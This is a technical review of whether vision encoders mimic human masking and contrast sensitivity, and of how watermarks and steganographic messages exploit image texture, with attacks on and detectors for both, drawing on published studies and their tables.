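*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave image encoders nine tests based on experiments with people. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. Six tests concerned detection on a plain background, two concerned masking, and one the apparent contrast of clearly visible stripes. The paper tested 43 encoders and two baselines: raw pixel values and ColorVideoVDP, a quality measure built to imitate human vision.

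For the masking tests, the researchers gave each encoder a mask alone and the same mask with a faint striped target. They compared the two lists of features, F₁ and F₂, by the angle between them:

S = (1/π) × arccos[F₁ · F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|)].

A value of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers used unrounded pixel values because rounding to whole grey levels often changes an image by more than the human threshold.

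They then took human thresholds at many mask contrasts and multiplied each threshold by ten factors from 0.5 to 2. Their score is the rank correlation between these factors and S. This score equals 1 if the distance between the features depends only on how far the target is above or below the human threshold, whatever the mask.

| | Target on plain grey | Target on stripes | Target on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
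| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14 with registers) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained by OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| SAM (ViT-L) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels, and one version of OpenCLIP, a family trained on pictures with captions, followed human masking closely, but SAM, a model for outlining objects, did not. Only 17 of the 43 encoders beat raw pixels when the mask was striped. The two OpenCLIP encoders in the table have the same architecture but different training, and they scored 0.88 and 0.40 with stripes. A network's architecture is therefore not enough to predict whether it has human-like masking.

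Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders learn masking more readily than detection because natural photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few faint patterns on plain backgrounds. They say the scores appear unrelated to performance on higher-level tasks. But in their supplement they report absolute correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 between classification performance and the scores for masking or apparent contrast, so it is unclear whether better models will show more human-like masking.

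An encoder can score high and still detect targets that people cannot see, because the score depends on the order of the distances, not on their size. An encoder ten times as sensitive as a person could still score 1. The best results suggest sensitivity below the human threshold. Five of the ten factors are below 1, so an encoder whose distance was zero for every target below the threshold could score at most 0.94, even if it ordered the rest perfectly. The highest scores were 0.955 with stripes and 0.981 with noise, both from versions of DINOv2, so the features of these encoders must differ somewhat even for targets too weak for people to see. The test also provided the mask without the target for comparison, which a program inspecting a single image would not have.

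Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, found a similar effect in photographs, using a small version of DINOv2. They calculated how much a tiny change in each part of a photograph affects a distance computed from the network's features. The distance changed less where local contrast was higher (rank correlation −0.86). This is better evidence about real textures than a test with stripes, but it comes from the same family of encoders that scored best in Cai and colleagues' study.

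The same network also has blind spots unrelated to texture. Its first step is a linear calculation that turns each square of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 values, into 384 numbers. At least 204 of the 588 independent ways to change the square therefore have no effect on anything the network computes afterwards. The distance of Saini and colleagues keeps only 64 combinations of these numbers in its main term, so at least 89% of the directions of change leave that term unaffected, to a first approximation. A designer with the network's weights could hide a change in such a blind spot, but a map of human thresholds would not help find it.

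In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed noise patterns of various frequencies and contrasts to eight open models that accept both pictures and text. They asked whether the image contained a pattern, using 25 different wordings, and defined the threshold as the contrast at which half of the answers were yes. No model matched human sensitivity in both its overall level and how it varied with frequency. The models were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, where human sensitivity is greatest, and some were more sensitive at high frequencies.

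The wording of the question changed the answers, particularly for the InternVL 2.5 models. Yes-or-no answers also depend on how readily a model answers yes, a problem that forced-choice tests avoid in people. The thresholds therefore measure a model's answers, which may reflect less than its features contain. The experiment showed the patterns without masks, so it provides no direct evidence about texture.

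### Detecting a change and being misled by it

Many researchers define a model's just noticeable difference (JND) by its output instead of its features. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images*, Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural (2021) distort an image in small steps until the model first gives a false label. They call the difference between the original and this distorted image the model's JND, because they take the false label to mean that the model has detected the change.

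This definition treats being misled as a form of detection. An ordinary classifier has labels for cats and cars but none for altered images, so a false label doesn't show that it has identified an alteration. The linear classifier shows why the two should be distinguished. Suppose one image has a score of 100 and another a score of 1,000, and the attacker lowers both by 502. Only the first label changes. By this definition, the second image has a JND ten times as large as the first because it started ten times as far from the boundary between labels, but the classifier is equally sensitive to changes in both.

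The measured JND also depends on the search method. Akan and colleagues use gradient descent on a cost that combines the model's error, the L2 distance from the original and two terms that keep the picture looking natural. A different attack might find a smaller change that still alters the label, so their result is an upper bound on the smallest misleading change.

*Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* takes the opposite approach and trains a small network to predict, for every feature of an image, the largest change that hardly alters the main model's output. The researchers tested it on ImageNet photographs with six classifiers, and on everyday scenes with six systems that find and outline objects. For most models, performance stayed stable up to the full predicted change and fell noticeably beyond it. Random noise of the same overall size reduced performance more,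 so the predictions identified features that matter less to the task.

These limits measure how much change a classifier tolerates before its label changes. Because the training deliberately makes the change large, a detector trained to read the same features might easily find a watermark within the classifier's JND, even though the label stays the same. The limit also doesn't cover every change of that size, because an attacker could choose a more harmful direction.

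### How far classifiers rely on texture

A change in texture might be more likely to mislead a model that recognises objects by their texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made this a prominent concern, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 ranked "Indian elephant" highest for that image, whereas people mostly went by shape. Training the same network on pictures with altered textures made it rely more on shape.

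Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the borrowed textures contained pieces of shape and filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by choosing among silhouette icons. In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. One filter smoothed texture while keeping strong edges. They also cut pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupted local shape but kept the texture. Twenty people and 12 models classified 800 photographs in 16 categories.

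| | Accuracy kept with smoothed texture | Accuracy kept with shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9% | 75.8% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the shuffled pieces, which a network that relied mainly on texture should have handled well. This is strong evidence that texture alone is not enough for it. The evidence that it hardly needs texture is weaker, because a similar setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the local variance. The basic network also lost much more accuracy than people did when the filter smoothed the texture. Modern training reduced both losses, and CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, came closest to people. The newest architecture in the comparison dates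 from 2023, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the models of 2026.

How much a classifier relies on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five sets of aerial and satellite images, and smoothing the texture substantially reduced accuracy on all of them. Fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so a texture that hides a change from a person may be what such a classifier uses to choose its label. However, smoothing is a large and often visible change, and a classifier that keeps its label after smoothing may still change it after a faint perturbation that an attacker has fitted to its weights.

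## Watermarks placed in textured regions

A watermark's owner knows its pattern, so the owner's program can detect the mark even when it is too faint for people to see. In the earlier example, a matched-template observer detected a change of one grey level in strong texture with a d-prime of 11.2. But owners want a stronger mark than the untouched picture would need, because people compress, crop and resize pictures before anyone checks them. Owners put most of the mark in textured regions, where the texture hides it.

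### From a secret key to a marked picture

The owner first feeds a secret key to a random number generator, which produces a pattern w of values such as +1 and −1. A program then computes a perceptual mask m from the picture x. In watermarking, this term means a map of permitted strengths, with high values where the picture should hide a change. The program multiplies the pattern by the map and adds the result to the picture:

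marked picture = x + a × m × w,

where a sets the overall strength. To check a picture later, the owner generates w again from the key and uses it as the template of a matched-template observer, whose total is high if the mark is present.

Chaban, Kinakh and colleagues (2026), in *NAWE*, use a mask that depends only on s, the standard deviation of the pixel values around each point:

mask = (s² + g b²) / (s² + b²).

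They credit the mask to Voloshynovskiy and colleagues, who introduced the noise visibility function in 1999. In this notation the function is v = b² / (s² + b²), with b set to 40 grey levels. It equals 1 in a flat area and falls toward 0 as the texture gets stronger. The mask is (1 − v) + g × v, a weighted average of full strength and the flat-area strength g, which the designer can set to any value above 0 and up to 1.

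Suppose g is 0.1 and half of a picture is almost flat (s = 2). The other half has strong texture (s = 80), except for one small patch of medium texture (s = 40). The program divides the mask by its root mean square over the picture, here 0.58, so that the designer can set the PSNR with a alone.

| Local standard deviation | Mask before normalisation | Change at 34 dB | Change at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
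| 2 | 0.10 | 0.9 grey levels | 0.45 grey levels |
| 40 | 0.55 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 0.82 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

Both PSNR values lie within the range that Chaban and colleagues tested. At 40 dB, the change in the flat half is less than half a grey level, so saving the picture with whole-number pixel values erases it. Cropping out the textured half would therefore leave a picture with no watermark.

Like the simplest JND formulas, this mask does not distinguish edges from texture. A clean edge between areas of brightness 98 and 158 gets a value of 0.42, the same as a texture with equal standard deviation, although the edge hides much less.

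Chaban and colleagues repeat one block of the pattern across the whole picture so that the mark survives cropping. The spacing between the copies also shows whether someone has rotated or resized the picture. Each block carries a message of 16 to 256 bits in an error-correcting code, plus some values, determined by the key, that the program uses to find where the block begins.

### What texture costs the detector

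Noise masking also makes the mark harder for the owner's program to detect. In the example at 34 dB, the mark is eight times as strong in the textured half as in the flat half, but the pixel values there vary 40 times as much. If the pixels are independent, each one provides a d-prime of 0.45 in the flat half and only 0.09 in the textured half. A mask therefore puts most of the mark where it is hardest to read with a simple detector.

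An owner who kept the original picture can avoid this by subtracting it. Chaban and colleagues instead estimate the unmarked picture with a denoiser, a program built to remove noise from photographs, and subtract the estimate. If the estimate were within about 5 grey levels of the original in the texture, and the mark stayed in the remainder, each textured pixel would contribute a d-prime of 1.4, three times as much as a flat pixel. The benefit of a perceptual mask thus depends on how well the detector can predict the texture.

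Their tests support this. With a neural denoiser at 40 dB, 7% of the bits were wrong on average after alterations such as compression, blur, noise and rotation. A simple Wiener filter roughly doubled that share. BM3D, a conventional denoiser, came within about one percentage point of the neural ones, so a good estimate of the picture matters more than using a neural network. Pattern size mattered as much as the choice of denoiser. Each value of the pattern normally covered a square of 2 by 2 pixels. Shrinking the square to one pixel raised the error rate by 8 percentage points, while enlarging it to 4 by 4 lowered the rate. Fine patterns are the hardest for people to see at an ordinary viewing distance, so making the pattern finer hides the watermark better but makes it less durable.

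### Strength measured in just noticeable differences

Other designers base the strength of the mark on models of visibility. Huang and Shi (1998), in *Adaptive image watermarking scheme based on visual masking*, sorted the blocks of a picture into classes by brightness and texture and gave each class its own strength. Christine Podilchuk and Wenjun Zeng, also in 1998, went further by using Watson's 1993 model, which gives a threshold for every DCT coefficient in every block.

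Wolfgang, Podilchuk and Delp (2007), in *Perceptual Watermarks for Digital Images and Video*, explain the rule. If a coefficient X exceeds its just noticeable difference J, the program replaces it with

X + J × w,

and otherwise leaves it alone. The values of w come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. To detect the mark, the program subtracts the original picture, divides each difference by J and computes the correlation with w. The result is close to 1 for an intact mark and close to 0 for a picture that has a different mark or none.

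J is not a strict limit under this rule, because a normally distributed value lies beyond ±1 about 32% of the time, which makes almost a third of the changes larger than one JND. Wolfgang and colleagues say that informal studies found no objectionable effect, and suggest that the visual model may leave out some masking. Informal viewing is weak evidence, particularly since Watson's pooling rule implies that changes that are each below the threshold can be visible together.

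The number of marked coefficients ranged from 14,745 to 28,504 in the six reported pictures and was highest in those with large textured areas. A longer mark makes it easier to tell many different marks apart, for example one for each customer. The adaptive rule helps most in pictures that combine smooth and busy areas, because a mark of equal strength everywhere would have to be faint enough to stay hidden in the smoothest part.

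### The objection from compression

Lossy compression discards what viewers will not miss, so it seems likely to discard a change they will not notice. Cox, Kilian and colleagues (1996) therefore argued in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* that a mark must lie in the perceptually significant components of a picture to survive ordinary processing and deliberate attack. A patent on the method, *Secure Spread Spectrum Watermarking for Multimedia Data* (2001), also describes putting the mark in the most significant components while keeping it virtually imperceptible.

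One early watermarking technique copied a patch of texture into another area with the same texture. This hid the mark well, but blurring could destroy it.

Cox and colleagues instead applied the DCT to the whole picture and multiplied selected low-frequency coefficients by 1 + 0.1 × w, where w is a value from the mark, so that large coefficients changed most. They suggested a mark of 1,000 values. Wolfgang and colleagues say the mark survives strong compression, and even printing and scanning. But they criticize the method because each coefficient affects the entire picture, so the program cannot make the mark weaker in the sky and stronger in the gravel.

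A perceptual mask can meet the objection, because a particular change to an important component may be invisible. In the earlier example of Watson's rule, a coefficient of 64 with a base threshold of 4 had a masked threshold of about 28. If JPEG rounds this coefficient to a multiple of 16, the original stays at 64 but a marked value of 92 becomes 96, so the mark survives. In a flat block where the coefficient is 0, the same rounding would return a change of 4 to 0. Podilchuk and Zeng's rule leaves such coefficients unmarked and marks the large ones, which compression has to keep because they make up the visible texture.

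JPEG cannot take full advantage of masking because it uses one table of step sizes for every block, and these steps have to suit smooth areas as well as busy ones. A watermark can follow the local visibility thresholds, so textured regions can hold invisible changes larger than JPEG's rounding errors.

A detector can add up what is left of the mark. Wolfgang and colleagues compressed a marked picture of a garden to various sizes and measured the correlation at each size.

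| Bits per pixel | 1.18 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the mark | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Even the last correlation, 0.08, would be easy to distinguish from chance. It is almost ten standard deviations above zero, because the correlation for an unrelated mark of 14,745 values has a standard deviation of only about 0.008. By then the picture looked so poor that Wolfgang and colleagues considered it of little commercial value.

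These results come from a single picture, the detector had the original, and Podilchuk was assessing her own method. The paper also reports that resizing by a fraction of a pixel gave poor detection, because the mark no longer lined up with the pattern. Cox and colleagues had found that averaging more than ten copies with different marks effectively removes all of them.

The objection still applies to processing that removes fine detail. In Chaban and colleagues' tests, their method did worse than its competitors against filtering, restoration and noise. They note that blurring and denoising suppress the mark very effectively, although severe blur also spoils the picture.

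### Learned watermarks

Many current systems learn the pattern instead of generating it from a key. An embedder network takes a picture and a message and outputs the change to make, and an extractor network recovers the message. Developers train the two together, cropping, recolouring and compressing the marked pictures before the extractor receives them. The training score rewards correct message bits and penalises visible change.

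Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, argue that the usual penalties, such as the mean squared error, are poor substitutes for human vision. Their system, from Meta, has no such penalty. It trains the embedder against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. But it keeps a fixed JND map and adds

a × w × JND(x)

to the picture, where w is now the embedder's output. Souček and colleagues took this step from Watermark Anything (WAM), a system that can also locate marked areas within a picture. They compute the map at the picture's full resolution, because a mark that the program designs on a small copy and then enlarges can spill from an edge into the flat area beside it.

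They compared the systems on 1,000 generated pictures. The visibility score comes from a model fitted to Meta's own viewing tests, and a score of 1 means 75% of observers would notice the difference. For message recovery, the table gives the share of correct bits after cropping, JPEG compression and a brightness change, all applied together, and guessing would give 50%.

| System | Message length | PSNR | Visibility | Correct bits |
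|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything | 32 bits | 41.4 dB | 0.95 | 62% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 bits | 53.7 dB | 1.07 | 74% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 48.7 dB | 0.45 | 69% |
| InvisMark | 94 bits | 46.6 dB | 0.26 | 94% |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 48.9 dB | 0.34 | 91% |

Video Seal 0.0, an earlier system, has the best PSNR in the table, but its watermark is the most visible because the changes are concentrated in a few conspicuous spots. Pixel Seal clearly improves on Video Seal and Watermark Anything. InvisMark was less visible than Pixel Seal and recovered a larger share of its bits in this test, but its message is much shorter. After geometric changes alone, such as cropping, InvisMark recovered 77% of its bits, compared with 95% for Pixel Seal.

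An owner who is only checking for a known message can tolerate many wrong bits. Video Seal 1.0 recovered 69% of its 256 bits on average, and an unmarked picture would match that many by chance less than one time in a billion. Reading an unknown message from those bits would require strong error correction.

Souček and colleagues also removed or changed parts of Pixel Seal and tested the results on 100 photographs.

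| Version | PSNR | Visibility | Correct bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.0 dB | 0.44 | 94% |
| No JND map | 43.1 dB | 1.34 | 97% |
| No discriminator | 44.9 dB | 0.96 | 97% |
| Mild penalty on squared pixel error added | 47.1 dB | 0.41 | 91% |
| Mark amplified 2.5 times for the discriminator | 50.1 dB | 0.30 | 86% |

Removing the map tripled the visibility score and improved message recovery by only three percentage points. Part of this difference arose because the typical change, judging by PSNR, was also 57% larger without the map. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of where the map puts the change. Still, removing the map affected visibility much more than dropping the pixel penalty, which had hardly any effect.

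The learned mark lies mostly along the edges of objects, where the map has high values. Strong edges hide little in viewing tests, so a map that distinguished edges from disordered texture might hide the mark better. Souček and colleagues did not test such a map.

Watermarks built on older ideas remain competitive with learned systems. Chaban and colleagues compared their keyed pattern with four learned systems across 156 settings of common alterations, at matched PSNR. Their pattern had the lowest share of wrong bits after geometric and colour changes, while the learned systems, particularly TrustMark and Watermark Anything, did better after filtering and noise. They caution that equal PSNR does not mean equal visibility.

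Learned watermarking systems may also lack the secret key that traditional ones use. Anyone who has the extractor can then read the mark, so organisations that want privacy have to train and maintain their own networks. *FiLM-CAM* (Kulthe, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) builds a key into a single shared network. The extractor is trained to output only zeros when given the wrong key. Someone with the right key can also subtract the mark and recover the original image with a PSNR of about 54 dB, a typical error of half a grey level. The key controls who can read the mark or remove it cleanly, but it is no evidence that the mark would survive other kinds of processing.

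### Detecting that a picture has a mark

A program can detect a watermark without decoding it. In *AWPD*, Ao, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 94,000 marked pictures, covering nine types of watermark, and 96,000 unmarked ones. They trained a network, FSNet, on eight types and tested it on the ninth. The test used equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures, so guessing would be right half of the time.

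| Type of mark left out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 98.5% |
| DWT | 94.5% |
| DCT | 93.1% |
| StegaStamp | 91.5% |
| Stable Signature | 90.1% |
| SynthID | 89.4% |
| Tree-Ring | 85.9% |
| Last binary digit (LSB) | 59.4% |
| Patchwork | 58.7% |

For seven of the nine types, the network usually recognised the marks without having seen that type before. Invisible marks can therefore be detected statistically even without the key. In the earlier calculation, a program that did not know the pattern had a d-prime of only 0.40, but that assumed a purely random pattern in an equally random texture. Real marking programs apparently leave regular traces that several of them share, and accuracy fell when Ao and colleagues removed related types from the training data together.

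General-purpose networks also did well on several types of watermark. A standard vision transformer reached 99.1% accuracy on the DCT mark, better than FSNet. Some marks, such as Tree-Ring, are added by a generator while it makes the picture. If the unmarked test pictures did not come from the same generator, some of the accuracy on these marks could come from detecting other traces of the generator.

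Ao and colleagues designed their network to find unusual fine detail, and they suggest that marks in the last binary digit and Patchwork marks leave little of it. The network failed on both, but another detector might still find them. Ao and colleagues did not test Pixel Seal. Training against a discriminator might make a mark harder for other programs to notice, but a discriminator that looks for visible flaws may miss subtler traces.

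These accuracies are too low for searching a large collection in which marks are rare. The published scores for SynthID, Google's watermark, imply that FSNet found about 82% of the marked pictures and wrongly flagged about 4% of the unmarked ones. If one picture in 100 had a mark, only about a fifth of the flagged pictures would have one.

### Removal by generative models

A perfect perceptual compressor would discard every change that people cannot see, including an invisible watermark. JPEG is far from perfect, but a generative model that rebuilds a picture from a damaged version can come closer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit on what any detector can find after such a reconstruction. In terms of signal detection, the result is

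d-prime ≤ L × Δ / σ.

Here Δ is the L2 size of the watermark. The attack adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a representation of the picture before the model rebuilds it. L measures how much that representation enlarges the difference between the marked and unmarked pictures. The limit applies even to a detector that has the secret key. Having the original does not help either, because the limit comes from comparing two known pictures.

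A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures can find at most 9% of the marked ones if L × Δ / σ is 1, 37% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 4. The theorem therefore guarantees removal only when the noise is large enough compared with the watermark. For a neural network's representation, calculating L for a given picture requires both the marked and the unmarked version, so an attacker who has only the marked one cannot verify the guarantee, though the attack may still work.

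Zhao and colleagues have a second theorem about how the picture will look, which their proof of removal does not cover. If a model can restore a noisy version of the unmarked picture to within a certain distance of the original, it can do the same for the marked version almost as reliably. Whether any model can restore a picture from that much noise has to be tested by experiment.

Placing a mark in texture helps its owner here, because texture can hide a larger change. In the example at 34 dB, the mask allows a change of 0.9 grey levels in the flat half and 7.1 in the textured half. The L2 size of this mark is 5.7 times that of a mark limited to 0.9 levels everywhere, so an attacker would need 5.7 times as much noise for the same L and the same guarantee. But a model can also invent new detail in texture without a viewer noticing. A rebuilt patch of gravel may have every stone in a different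 place and still look right to anyone who doesn't have the original. The PSNR would be low, but the picture would still be usable.

Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures. Detectors recognised every marked picture before the attacks.

| Watermark | PSNR of the marked photographs | Result of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | 39.4 dB | Over 99% removed |
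| RivaGAN | 40.6 dB | Over 99% removed |
| SSL | 41.8 dB | Over 99% removed |
| StegaStamp | 28.5 dB | Removed only with much more noise and a greater loss of quality |

The reported removal rate for RivaGAN is 98%, with a PSNR above 30 dB compared with the original. At 30 dB the typical error is about 8 grey levels, more than three times the change made by the watermark. Some reconstructions were visibly blurred but still scored well on PSNR and SSIM, which are insensitive to blur, so these scores understate the damage. StegaStamp resisted removal longest, but it had visibly blurred the pictures from the start. The theorem predicts this trade-off, since a larger mark takes more noise to remove.

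The theorem guarantees little about removing a mark that changes what the picture contains. Tree-Ring, for example, puts a pattern into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture. The result looks natural, but it can differ greatly from the picture the model would have made without the mark, so Δ can be large. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted their attacks, and they recommend such marks, which they call semantic. Semantic marks do not depend on masking, because the viewer never sees an unmarked version. But they cannot protect an existing photograph whose content has to stay the same.

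Semantic marks are not always safe from removal. In *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarks for diffusion models and reported removing or substantially weakening several while preserving perceptual quality. Their attacker had the public model that made the picture and could query the detector, which is more access than Zhao and colleagues assumed. Gaussian Shading, which spreads its message throughout the model's starting noise, resisted the attack.

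## Secret messages in texture and the models trained to find them

A hidden message fails as soon as someone can tell it is there, whereas a watermark can still work after a program detects it. Steganographers often change a pixel by only one grey level, which viewers are unlikely to notice anywhere in the picture, since Wu and colleagues' visibility formula allows at least three levels even on a flat surface. Steganographers still prefer texture because a program cannot predict pixel values accurately there and so has trouble telling altered pixels from unaltered ones.

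Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, explain that detectors can find changes along clean edges because simple curves fit the pixel values there. They recommend changing only regions that are unpredictable in every direction. Such a region may look smooth to a viewer. For example, random noise from the camera's sensor can make a plain wall photographed in dim light a good place to hide a message.

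### Giving every pixel a cost

The sender starts with an unaltered image, called the cover, and computes a score for changing each pixel, which should be high where a change would be easy to detect. According to *Off-By-One Implementation Error in J-UNIWARD* (2023), the sender then uses a coding method such as syndrome-trellis codes to store the message with the lowest total score across the changed pixels.

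The recipient can read the message without the costs or the original picture, because it is encoded in sums of pixel values. Suppose a, b and c are the last binary digits of three pixels. The first message bit is 0 if a + c is even and 1 if it is odd, and the second depends on b + c in the same way. To reverse only the first bit, the sender can change either a alone or both b and c. If changing a, in clear sky, costs 5, and changing b and c, in grass, costs 0.5 each, she changes b and c for a total cost of 1. Syndrome-trellis codes let her make this kind of choice across the whole image.

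With ideal coding, the lowest expected cost for a given message length comes from changing each pixel by +1 with probability

e^(−k r) / (1 + 2e^(−k r)),

and by −1 with the same probability. Here r is the pixel's cost, and k is a number that the sender adjusts until the image holds exactly the right amount of data. A higher k means fewer changes and a shorter message. The following values are for an image in which half of the pixels have a cost of 0.5 and the other half a cost of 5.

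| | k = 1 | k = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of +1 at a cost of 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Chance of +1 at a cost of 5 | 0.007 | Less than one in a billion |
| Message length | 0.83 bits per pixel | 0.40 bits per pixel |

With the shorter message, nearly all the changes are in the half of the image where they are harder to detect, and about 16% of the pixels in that half change. The altered image has a PSNR of about 59 dB, far higher than the 34 to 49 dB typical of the watermarks described earlier.

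Most experiments simulate ideal coding by changing pixels at random with these probabilities. *Image Steganography based on Iteratively Adversarial Samples of A Synchronized-directions Sub-image* (2021) compared this simulation with real syndrome-trellis codes and found consistent detection results.

### HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD

The methods differ mainly in how they compute the penalty for changing each pixel. HUGO collects statistics on the differences between neighbouring pixels and penalises changes to those statistics. It gives a high weight to common combinations of differences and a low weight to rare ones, which mostly come from complex regions.

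WOW applies three filters, which respond to horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. For each pixel, it computes a suitability value in each direction, which is high if a change to the pixel would coincide with strong detail in that direction. The penalty for changing the pixel is the sum of the reciprocals of the three values, so one low value is enough to make the penalty high.

S-UNIWARD uses similar filters but measures relative change. If X is the cover, Y the altered image and W the output of a filter at one place, the total distortion is

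D(X, Y) = Σ |W(X) − W(Y)| / (σ + |W(X)|),

where the sum covers every place and all three directions. The constant σ, which Holub and colleagues set to 1, prevents division by zero. The cost of a pixel is the value of D when that pixel alone changes by one grey level.

Suppose, for simplicity, that changing a pixel shifts one filter output in each direction by 0.5. (The real filters spread each change over 16 by 16 outputs.)

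| Surroundings | Filter outputs before the change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat area | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Clean edge | 40, 0, 0 | 1.01 |
| Texture | 20, 15, 10 | 0.10 |

The edge produces the strongest single filter output, but changing it gets ten times the distortion score of changing the texture, because the edge is still predictable in two directions. The formula resembles gain control in human vision, except that human suppression pools many orientations, while in S-UNIWARD detail in one direction does not lower the score for a change in another.

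Holub and colleagues compared the methods on a picture with pillars and some textured areas. HUGO often changed the edges of the pillars, while S-UNIWARD kept to the texture and WOW placed its changes similarly. Across 10,000 photographs, S-UNIWARD and WOW were about equally hard for a hand-built detector to detect, and both were harder than HUGO. An improved version of HUGO came close to S-UNIWARD for long messages. A method that penalized changes to every pixel equally did poorly at all message lengths.

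Later methods include HILL, which averages its embedding costs over squares of 15 by 15 pixels. MiPOD, from *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*, derives its costs from a statistical model of the image and the most powerful detector for that model, while the other methods set theirs by rules of thumb. *Digital image steganography using universal distortion* calls the relation between distortion and detectability a hard and open problem, so only tests against detectors can show how well those rules work.

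### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can raise a false alarm on an unaltered image or miss a message in an altered one. Its detection error is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, at the criterion that makes this average smallest. The error is 50% for guessing and 0% for perfect detection. Message rate is the number of message bits per pixel of the cover. At 0.4 bits per pixel, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds a message of about 3.3 kilobytes.

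Before neural networks, the standard detector was the spatial rich model (SRM). It computes 34,671 statistics, mostly from errors in predicting pixels from their neighbours, and passes them to a group of simple classifiers. *Yedrouj-Net* (2018) compared the SRM with three early neural detectors on BOSSbase, a collection of 10,000 greyscale photographs from several cameras. In *Code-Level Cost Function Generation for Spatial Image Steganography*, Wang, Yi and Wu (2026) tested SRNet, a deeper network, on pictures of the same size from the same collection.

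| Detector | S-UNIWARD, 0.2 bits per pixel | S-UNIWARD, 0.4 | WOW, 0.2 | WOW, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 36.6% | 24.7% | 36.5% | 25.5% |
| Xu-Net | 39.1% | 27.2% | 32.4% | 20.7% |
| Ye-Net | 40.0% | 31.2% | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Yedroudj-Net | 36.7% | 22.8% | 27.8% | 14.1% |
| SRNet | 21.7% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 10.5% |

Xu-Net and Ye-Net beat the hand-built statistics on WOW but not on S-UNIWARD. SRNet made less than half as many errors as SRM at 0.4 bits per pixel. SRNet's results come from a separate experiment, which may have divided or shrunk the pictures differently, and *Steganalysis of Image with Adaptively Parametric Activation* (2022) notes that how pictures are shrunk affects detection. But *Pytorch implementation of SRNet* gives the original paper's accuracy as 89.77% for S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel, an error of 10.2%, so the low figure does not depend on one laboratory.

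Networks also improved detection in JPEG files, where senders change the compressed coefficients instead of the pixels. *JPEG Steganalysis Based on DenseNet* (2017) tested J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of S-UNIWARD, at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient. The error was 17.8% with hand-built statistics, 14.2% with an earlier network and 10.8% with the paper's own. At 0.1 bits, even the best of the three had an error of 37.3%.

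Senders' methods have improved too. Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite the programs that compute the costs, and kept the versions whose messages were hardest for SRNet to detect. They also gave it passages from 228 papers on steganography and notes on earlier successes. The new version of HILL, for example, combines the original filter's output with the difference between each pixel and the median of its neighbourhood, and the result is high only where both are high. Wang and colleagues trained a new SRNet for every method and message rate, and also tested the new programs on BOWS2, an image collection not used in the search.

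| Costs, at 0.4 bits per pixel | SRNet's error on BOSSbase | SRNet's error on BOWS2 |
|---|---|---|
| HILL | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| HILL, rewritten | 20.4% | 34.8% |
| WOW | 10.5% | 16.1% |
| WOW, rewritten | 14.2% | 23.4% |
| S-UNIWARD | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| S-UNIWARD, rewritten | 15.9% | 25.4% |

At 0.1 bits per pixel on BOWS2, SRNet's error for the rewritten HILL was 48.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that better costs help against SRNet, even after retraining. But the search selected the costs for how well they evade SRNet, so a detector of another design might find the changes more easily.

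Other methods train a network to hide one whole picture inside another, which means hiding far more data than 0.4 bits per pixel. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tested eight detectors on seven such methods. It measured the chance that a detector gives a random altered picture a higher score than a random unaltered one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the ALASKA2 photographs, the detector SiaStegNet reached at least 0.98 against all seven methods.

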